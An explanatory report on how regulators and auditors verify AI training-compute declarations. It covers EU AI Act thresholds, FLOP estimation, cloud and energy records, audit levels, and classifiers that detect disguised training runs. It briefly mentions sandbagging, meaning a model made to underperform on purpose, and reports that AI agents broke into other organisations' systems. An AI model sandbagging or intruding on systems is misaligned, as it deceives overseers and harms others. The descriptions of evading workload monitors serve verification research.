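# Verifying AI compute use, and whether alternative hardware stacks can make the checks independent

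## What is a compute-use declaration, and what can be wrong with it?

A compute-use declaration is a developer's statement of how much computing it used on an AI model, on what hardware and for what purpose. Governments have started to ask for these declarations because large-scale computing is expensive, physical and countable, and because the amount used in training is a rough early indicator of what a model will be able to do. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to a declared amount of training compute. Newer US state laws do something similar more loosely, and researchers have sketched treaties under which rival governments would make declarations to each other. All of these laws and proposals depend on someone being able to tell a true declaration from a false one. Verification researchers call the party whose computing is being checked the prover, and the party checking it the verifier.

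Apertus, a language model from a Swiss public project led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, is a convenient example because its makers published so much about it. Its model card, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, lists 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), 15 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), arithmetic in a 16-bit number format, 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the training program Megatron-LM. According to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*, the training took three months.

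The GH200 is an accelerator, a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Those three months were a training run, in which the chips process the data and adjust the model's parameters. Inference is the computing that produces answers when people put questions to the finished model. Regulators mostly care about training, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

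The Apertus card gives no FLOP total, but a standard rule of thumb gives an estimate of about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the parameters and tokens. The hardware entries give only an upper limit. Running 4,096 chips for three months comes to just under 9 million chip-hours, which shows how much computation the chips could have done at full speed. Chips run slower than that because they wait for data and for each other. The actual total therefore depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, which often only the developer knows. An accurate figure can also cover more than the run in question. EPFL's *Apertus* mentions an investment of over 10 million GPU hours, but that figure includes research into other models, so using it for this run would overstate the total.

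### The hardware stack

An accelerator is useless without the equipment and software around it. The whole assembly is a hardware stack, and most AI developers use Nvidia's.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia's version |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Carries out the arithmetic | H100, GH200, B200 |
| Interconnect | Moves numbers between chips, so that thousands of them can train one model | NVLink |
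| Driver | Loads work onto the chip and reads its counters | Nvidia's GPU driver |
| Compiler | Translates program code into instructions for one type of chip | NVCC |
| Kernel libraries | Supply kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication | cuBLAS, cuDNN |
| Framework support | Connects the lower layers to the software in which researchers write models | PyTorch's CUDA version, Megatron-LM |

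CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, covers most of the software rows. When a researcher runs a line of Python that multiplies two matrices, the framework picks a kernel from a library, the driver sends the kernel to the chip, and the interconnect passes the result to any other chips that need it.

A verifier can look for evidence at each of these layers, but has to rely on whoever made that layer. If the driver's counters show that a chip was idle all night, that evidence is only as reliable as the driver. In the Apertus run, Nvidia supplied the chips, the driver and the training program. The dependence can extend to the number format used in training. NVIDIA's (2026) model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model released in June 2026, describes training in NVFP4, the company's own four-bit number format, and lists only Nvidia chip families as supported hardware.

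### Who has to declare what

The EU has the most explicit duty. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can fall due before training ends. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission tells providers to estimate the total before the main run starts, since they have to reserve the chips by then anyway. The guidelines do not bind providers, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

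The Commission asks for little detail in the notice. The provider gives its estimated compute to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and describes how it arrived at the estimate, which need only be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. A provider that honestly reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used anywhere from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, and one whose true total is slightly over the threshold can report a figure slightly under it in good faith.

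The Commission's minimum gives an auditor little to work with. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that notices also include the training duration, the number and type of accelerators, the expected utilisation and the model's basic design. The Apertus card covers more of that list than the Commission's minimum does.

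Every provider of a general-purpose model must also keep more detailed technical documentation, except for some open-source models below the 10^25 mark. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the computational resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the official *Model Documentation Form* both state that the provider keeps this file and hands it over only when asked. The main training run of Apertus used roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 mark that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models and below the 10^25 mark that triggers a notice.

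The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change the compute threshold or the two-week notice. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. In the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, passing over the articles on the threshold and the notice.

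The duties had applied since August 2025, but without penalties. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, so its first step is unlikely to be a fine.

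The 10^25 threshold may change. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26 because the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. A higher threshold would make a verifier's job easier because there would be fewer declarations to check, and each would concern a run that is harder to hide.

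In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power, regardless of what ran on them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The remaining rules are state laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, uses the same threshold. California's law requires developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but not to report how much compute they used. A developer there therefore declares implicitly whether its model is over the threshold, by acting as if the law does or does not cover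 it. A verifier would still have to check whether the developer was right.

### Understating a run and not declaring one

A dishonest developer can break such a rule by understating a run it declares or by leaving a run out. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems, as do Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND on how states could check each other's compliance.

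If a provider understates a run's compute, the verifier can at least examine the model and the claimed cluster, duration and quantity of data. A lie about one of these has to be consistent with the others. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report total compute twice, once calculated from the hardware and once from the model's design, so that a large gap would give the verifier reason to ask questions.

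An undeclared run leaves no such paperwork, so the verifier has to start from the chips and check whether the declared work accounts for everything they did. Baker and colleagues split this task into accounting for the use of every known data centre and making sure that there are no hidden ones. Satellite images or intelligence work may help with hidden sites, but they are of little use against a developer who trains a model in a known data centre and describes the work as inference for customers.

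Understating a run and failing to declare one overlap, because an understated run includes undeclared compute. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model and declares 0.9 × 10^25. The developer must then either falsely attribute the chip-hours used for the other 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to other work or leave them unreported. A verifier who could account for all the chip-hours would catch both offences, while one who examines only declared runs would at best catch the understatement.

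### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

How hard this is depends on who is checking whom. A domestic regulator can use the law to demand records, punish false answers and protect employees who come forward. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and access to the hosting infrastructure when it evaluates a model. That access can include everything the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also appoint independent experts and require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at.

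A regulator with such powers can take some things on trust. If the chip maker's signed records show 4,096 chips busy for ninety days, and the chip maker has no stake in the result, the records are usually enough.

The European powers still have gaps. The access rules cover the evaluation of a finished model, which may be hosted for users on different machines from the ones that trained it. The Omnibus gave the AI Office the power to carry out on-site inspections for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not for training runs as such. Cloud companies hold records that would help estimate the size of a run, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives anyone the authority to obtain them.

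Rival states are in a much worse position. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a government determined to hide a violation, for projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. No court has authority over both states, and neither has much reason to accept a signature from a chip that the other designed or manufactured, since the maker could have built in a way to forge it. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that relies on features inside the chip. The state under inspection will also worry that a foreign monitoring device in its data centre is there to steal its model.

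Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip features and the external monitoring devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work against a loyal workforce.

Real cases can fall between the two settings. When the AI Office examines an American developer that trained on American chips, it has legal powers over the developer's business in Europe, but all the technical evidence may come from companies under US jurisdiction. That is tolerable while relations with the US are good, but it means a regulator also has reason to want some evidence that does not pass through the developer or its chip supplier.

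### Three meanings of "substitute"

One way to get such evidence is to repeat part of the work on different hardware. Whether that is possible depends on how "substitute" is defined, and the usual definition is wrong for this purpose.

People who ask whether another stack can replace Nvidia's are normally asking about production, meaning whether a developer could train its next model on chips from AMD, Google or Huawei, on time and at an acceptable cost. A production substitute has to work well at every layer in the table above and across thousands of chips at once.

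A verifier may need much less. Suppose the prover hands over two copies of the model, saved a few hours apart midway through training, and the data used between them. The verifier reruns the same steps from the first copy and compares the result with the second. The replay is called bit-exact if the two match in every digit, and approximate if they match closely enough that the declared work is the only plausible explanation.

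Speed hardly matters to the verifier. One per cent of the Apertus run is about 90,000 chip-hours. On chips five times slower, the same work would take about 450,000 chip-hours, or nineteen days on a thousand chips. No developer would choose to train a model that way, but an auditor who checks a few runs a year could accept it. The verifier also doesn't need mature tools for inventing new models, because the prover has already written the program.

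Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round at different points, so an honest replay on another stack tends to give slightly different results from the original. In an approximate replay, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a prover who knows that tolerance has some room to cheat within it. A bit-exact replay leaves no such room, but the second stack must reproduce the first stack's arithmetic exactly, including every rounding step, perhaps slowly and in software. An excellent production substitute could therefore be incapable of bit-exact replay, even if a machine too slow to train anything could do it.

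The kind of replay needed depends partly on who is checking the declaration. A domestic regulator that can also demand the logs and question the engineers might accept an approximate match. Rival states would argue over every discrepancy, so they have more reason to require results that match digit for digit.

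## How is training compute counted, and can a regulator cross-check the number?

Re-running even 1% of a large training run takes a lot of computing, so an auditor would normally start by calculating the run's compute from the hardware or from the model. The two results should roughly agree. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines and lets providers choose between them.

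The hardware estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the top speed the manufacturer lists for the chip, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves. If the number of chips changed during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results.

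The architecture estimate ignores the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or four. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In a dense model, that means all of them.

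### Both estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This simple formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. That computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues' more detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which differs from the simple total by only about 6%. The gap is small because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and used passages of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of the training. The simple formula would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

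The hardware estimate starts from Meta's 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a listed peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At full speed the cluster would perform 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day and finish the job in 27 days. Real clusters are slower, and Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. The same run would therefore take 45 days at 60%, 68 days at 40% and 136 days at 20%. An auditor who knows only the number of chips and the dates can estimate the compute only to within a threefold range. The Commission also has to assume a utilisation figure, and uses 50% in its worked examples.

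Using the developer's own utilisation figure can make the comparison worthless. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. When that figure goes into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving six times parameters times tokens, which is the architecture formula. The two totals then match even if the token count is false. The comparison is useful to an auditor only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as similar runs on the same chips or the auditor's own timing of the developer's program.

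### What moves the result

Halving the number of bits in the number format typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the format. A model trained in 8-bit arithmetic therefore has the same declared compute as an identical one trained in 16-bit, but it may need only half the chip-hours. An auditor who estimates compute from chip-hours can be off by a factor of two if they assume the wrong format. When a developer ran several formats on the same chips and the chip-hours can't be split between them, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed for the smallest format, so that any error overstates the compute.

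The architecture estimate doesn't depend on who made the chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B on Google TPUs, Amazon Trainiums or Huawei Ascends would still take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For the hardware estimate, the auditor has to replace Nvidia's peak speed with the other vendor's figure. All of these figures are the vendors' own claims, including Nvidia's 989 trillion FLOP per second.

An exaggerated peak doesn't change the compute total if utilisation is measured against that same peak. Suppose a chip performs 300 trillion operations per second during training. Utilisation is 30% if its maker lists a peak of 1,000 trillion and 60% if the maker lists 500 trillion, but the total is the same. The error arises when an auditor takes a utilisation typical of Nvidia clusters, say 40%, and applies it to a chip that rarely gets near its listed peak. Timing large matrix multiplications on a few sample chips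 would give the auditor a ceiling on the chip's speed that doesn't depend on the datasheet. If the maker only rents the chip out, though, the auditor has to run that test inside the maker's own cloud.

Training programs also repeat work. Storing every intermediate result of the forward pass takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out of the total they declare, so the chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a run declared at 1.0 × 10^25. Engineers therefore measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation covers only the operations the model needs, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes the repeats.

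An auditor reading the chips' activity records would see the higher total and have to test the developer's explanation for the difference. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, regard excluding recomputation as a loophole.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Training a model that has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token takes 6 × 50 billion operations per token, so an auditor who used the full trillion would overstate the total twentyfold. An auditor with access to the model's files can count the parameters and see how many sub-networks each token passes through, so these figures would be hard for a developer to misstate. The number of training tokens is much easier to misstate because the finished model contains no direct record of it.

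### Which computing belongs to the model?

Both formulas work best for a run in which a model processes a large body of text once. Developers also use compute for later stages, known as post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its early reasoning model R1 on post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite.

Much post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, another program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the compute can go into producing the attempts. Erben and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, as an extreme example. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so an estimate based on the learning step alone would miss more than 99% of the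 total. Erben and colleagues would count the search as well, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been little use for training another model.

Other kinds of post-training add very little to the total. The research institute AllenAI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for the preference tuning of Tülu 405B, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

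Synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model, is harder to account for. If the data is not public, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any data the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, and the compute for all 100 is counted.

Generating synthetic data that is later discarded can account for most of the compute. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates ten trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generation takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so the ten trillion tokens take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the trillion tokens kept uses 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The other nine trillion leave no trace in the trained model, and the only record of them would be the developer's generation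 logs. Partly because rejection rates vary so much, Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data from the count, although they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

When a model is trained by distillation, meaning it learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, the Commission does not count the compute that went into training the teacher. Casper and colleagues object that this makes capable models look as if they took little compute to train. They point out that the direct development costs DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, under $6 million, left out the training of R1, the teacher V3 learned from.

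| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out, but count running it during the new model's training | Count, unless it is someone else's open model |
| Abandoned experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
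| Testing the model | Leave out | Leave out | Count, except tests done only to reduce risks to society |

These differences can be very large. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, as the experts in a new one. They would count only the largest of the ten, for a total of 10^25 FLOP plus any further training. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind all pre-existing weights that go into a model, for a total of 10^26 FLOP plus any further training.

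Companies that modify someone else's model also need a reliable figure for its original training compute. The European Commission treats such a company as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A single total is therefore not much use to an auditor without a breakdown. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Erben and colleagues would exempt activities that together make up less than 20% of the total from detailed tracking. This would spare developers a lot of bookkeeping, but it would also make it harder to tell whether a total close to a legal threshold is above or below it.

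### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates. They compared the two for 23 models, using data from the research group Epoch AI, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Even when outsiders have to guess some inputs, the methods usually agree to within a factor of two.

The study, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, though its editors stress that the conclusions are not the Centre's or the Commission's position. A gap of two to ten times would give a regulator reason to ask questions but would prove little, and even a factor of two is enough to move many models across a legal threshold.

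Their proposal to combine the two estimates by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product, also has a weakness. A provider with a hardware estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and an architecture estimate of 0.8 × 10^25 would get 0.98 × 10^25, just under the EU's threshold. Averaging makes sense when errors are random, but the provider supplies both estimates and may prefer a low result.

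The comparison will catch careless errors and a developer who changes one figure but forgets the others, but it won't catch one who changes the figures consistently. If Meta had declared half the tokens and 20% utilisation instead of 40%, both estimates would have fallen to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and 20% is still within the normal range. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of cross-checking can't detect fraudulent reporting.

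Detailed utilisation logs would be harder to fake than a single average. But a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues think regulators should consider accepting aggregate figures instead of a log for each chip. The usual measurements also can't separate two programs that share a chip. An auditor needs at least one figure from someone other than the party being audited to catch careful misreporting.

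### Electricity

An electricity supplier is one such source. An auditor can estimate from a cluster's energy use how many chip-hours it ran, and then calculate the approximate compute. If each chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts, the 68-day version of the Llama run would use about 32 gigawatt-hours. A developer who declared half the chip-hours would have to account for the other 16 gigawatt-hours.

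The energy figure that the AI Act requires from providers may be an estimate. A provider can produce one by multiplying its declared chip-hours by the chip's power rating, in which case the auditor learns nothing new. Meter readings or bills for the building would be much better evidence, provided they are detailed enough to separate the training cluster from everything else on the site.

A regulator can also learn little from energy use about what the chips were doing. A developer can acknowledge the electricity use but attribute it to customers' queries instead of training. Converting energy into FLOP also requires knowing the number format, because arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits takes less energy. Erben and colleagues cite an unusual design called BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with additions and cut the energy for those operations by a factor of 9 to 39.

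### Cloud records

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company's billing records show how many accelerators it rented, for how long, and how they were connected. Renting tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for months is good evidence of a large training run. Multiplying their combined peak speed by the rental period and a plausible utilisation rate gives an estimate of the compute used. Cloud companies also collect data on the traffic within and between machines, which can make the estimate more precise.

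Either way, the result is an upper limit for any one run, since the customer may have used part of the cluster for something else. The limit comes from the cloud company, which has its own reasons to keep accurate accounts. A developer that declares more compute than it rented must have used other machines. If it declares far less, it has to explain what it did with the rest, which raises the separate problem of telling training apart from other work. This comparison is the best paper check against an understated run, at least when the cloud company is independent of the developer.

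The figures used to calculate training compute often don't come from a source independent of the developer. Google designs its TPUs, runs the data centres and trains its models there, so the peak speed, chip-hours and utilisation for a Google model all come from Google. Meta and xAI have also built large clusters of their own. A developer that rents compute can split the work among several cloud companies, none of which sees the total.

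About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even if the EU gave its regulator a clear right to these records, the EU would need help from other governments, above all the US, or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, providers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. This would suit honest developers, but the regulator could infer little from a refusal, because the cloud company has no duty to cooperate.

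### Benchmark scores

An auditor can also estimate training compute from a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute increases, and those errors help to predict its benchmark scores. The auditor needs only access to the model, so the method works even if the developer owns its data centres and keeps them abroad.

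Comparing test scores with declared compute can pick out models that perform suspiciously well, but it is weak proof of hidden compute because better training methods or data can raise scores in the same way. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. Distillation can also raise scores, and the EU's counting rules exclude most of the compute it uses. Averaging scores over many different tests helps, since compute predicts overall performance better than the result on any one task.

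A developer that underreports its compute can also hide this by making its model do badly on purpose, a practice known as sandbagging. An honest developer with a more efficient new method will look as if it has underreported. A regulator should use benchmark scores to decide whom to investigate, then rely on other evidence.

### What auditors can get to see

The AI Office has the power to demand most of the inputs to these checks, including the chips, dates, token counts and utilisation. It has used that power, though apparently not for this purpose. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models in the systemic-risk category.

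The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention training compute. A company that does not answer can expect another request, and then a fine if it still does not reply.

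In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that they went to OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, so it is at least willing to press for more. Its capacity to do so is less certain. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

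Private auditors have no such powers and see only what the developer agrees to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels cover safety and security in general, but one of the main differences between them is access to compute records.

| Level | Evidence about compute | Can it find an undisclosed training run? | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
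|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's written statements about training | No | $300,000–600,000; possible already |
| AAL-2 | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | No | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Full compute accounting, with cryptographic evidence of where the logs came from | Major ones, if the accounting is good enough | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
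| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon, and Brundage and colleagues called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

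Most paper-based checks belong at about AAL-2, where the auditor looks at real records but assumes the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take compute claims largely on trust.

At AAL-3, auditors would depend much less on the developer, but they would still assume that their monitoring works and that nobody has tampered with the chips before delivery. They would not test their reliance on the chip supplier until AAL-4, where they would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and several teams with no shared dependencies would check the results separately.

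## How can an auditor rule out training runs that were never declared?

An undeclared run leaves no figures to cross-check, so an auditor has to start from the hardware. The usual method is compute accounting, which compares all the work a set of chips did with the work the developer has declared. It has four steps:

1. List the accelerators that the developer controls.
2. Estimate how much computing they did over a given period.
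3. Subtract the computing that verified declarations explain.
4. Judge whether the remainder could contain a forbidden run.

In the third step, the auditor can subtract only work they have verified, for example by re-running samples of it. Otherwise a developer could invent enough harmless work to cover a hidden run. The auditor must also account for work unrelated to AI, since some customers rent accelerators for scientific simulations or graphics. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors or agreeing on a separate check for it.

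### How small does the remainder have to be?

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the auditor can account for 90% of the cluster's compute, the remaining 10% is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the EU's threshold. To rule out a hidden run above that threshold, the auditor has to account for all but about 3%. That 3% is about 7 million of the cluster's 216 million chip-hours, equivalent to 3,200 chips running the whole time. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher, so the auditor could leave almost a third of the compute unexplained there.

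The acceptable remainder shrinks as clusters grow, or if the developer can take longer over the hidden run. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year on the same cluster would use only 0.8% of the total.

### Estimating the total and the explained part

There is no simple way to measure a chip's rate of computation from the outside. Its utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well the developer has programmed it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for computation using sensors outside the chips, such as power meters.

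| Option | How the auditor estimates total use | How the auditor estimates explained use |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient work | Count the hours for which chips were active | Divide the declared operations by the chip's peak speed times the best utilisation achievable in practice |
| B: convert power into operations | Measure power draw and multiply by the operations the chip performs per unit of energy | Take the declared operations and add a fixed allowance for repeated ones, or none at all |
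| C: match physical signatures | Count the hours for which chips were active | Count the hours in which power or network readings match those expected from a verified workload |

Active chip-hours are fairly easy to count. An electricity meter on each server's power supply would be enough, provided inspectors also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

The weak point of option A is the utilisation figure. Suppose the auditor in the example assumes that 40% is the best achievable, but an honest developer reaches only 38%. Its declared work then explains 95% of the chip-hours, and the missing 5% looks like a run well above the EU threshold. If the developer secretly reaches 45% instead, it can finish 90 days' worth of declared work in 80 days and use the other ten to do about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP without leaving a gap in the accounts. To get the unexplained remainder down to 3%, the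 auditor would have to know the best achievable utilisation to within about one percentage point. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could give honest developers technical help to reach the assumed figure, possibly in return for payment, but they warn that significant error may remain.

With Option B, the auditor doesn't have to guess utilisation but does need an accurate figure for operations per unit of energy. That figure depends on the number format, clock speed, temperature, cooling and how much data the chip moves. A power reading may therefore only give the auditor several possible operation counts, such as one if the chip was training a model and another if it was serving one.

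The strict versions of options A and B also conflict during training. Option A requires the developer to train as efficiently as possible, which often means recomputing intermediate results. The strictest form of option B doesn't allow for recomputation, so if a developer repeats the whole forward pass, a quarter of its measured operations will look unexplained. If it avoids recomputation to satisfy B, it may train more slowly and fail A. The conflict doesn't arise in inference, where chips normally have nothing to recompute.

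### Telling training from other work

Option C requires the auditor to recognise a workload from its physical effects. Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass and an optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would probably be difficult to classify workloads from power readings if a government were trying to hide them. Several experiments have since tested how well such classification works.

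In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, about half of which they disguised as something else. The other 537 were inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle time. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate training from everything else.

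The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of non-training work for training. That is a good result for a single chip, but if the whole cluster in the worked example did only honest inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 6.6 million chip-hours, nearly as many as the auditor can leave unexplained. A real training run would probably trigger alarms on the same chips for weeks, which would help to distinguish it from scattered errors. But errors may also cluster if some honest workload resembles training.

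Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises it had not seen in training. This fell to 92.2% when they included attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, and detection rates for those attacks ranged from 43% to 87%. The most successful one mixed a little training into a lot of inference and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA is a poor way to train a large new model from scratch, so this result matters more for rules on fine-tuning than for rules on very large runs.

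Training across several chips was much harder to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it even when the method was new. That is encouraging for auditors looking for large runs, which need thousands of chips, but the experiments used at most eight at a time.

All of these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. The operator's own software reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings from an inference job. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a planned follow-up project to replace the counters with separate sensors for this reason.

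Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested an outside sensor in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising the workload, and the classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. It detected the fourth, again LoRA mixed with inference, only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%.

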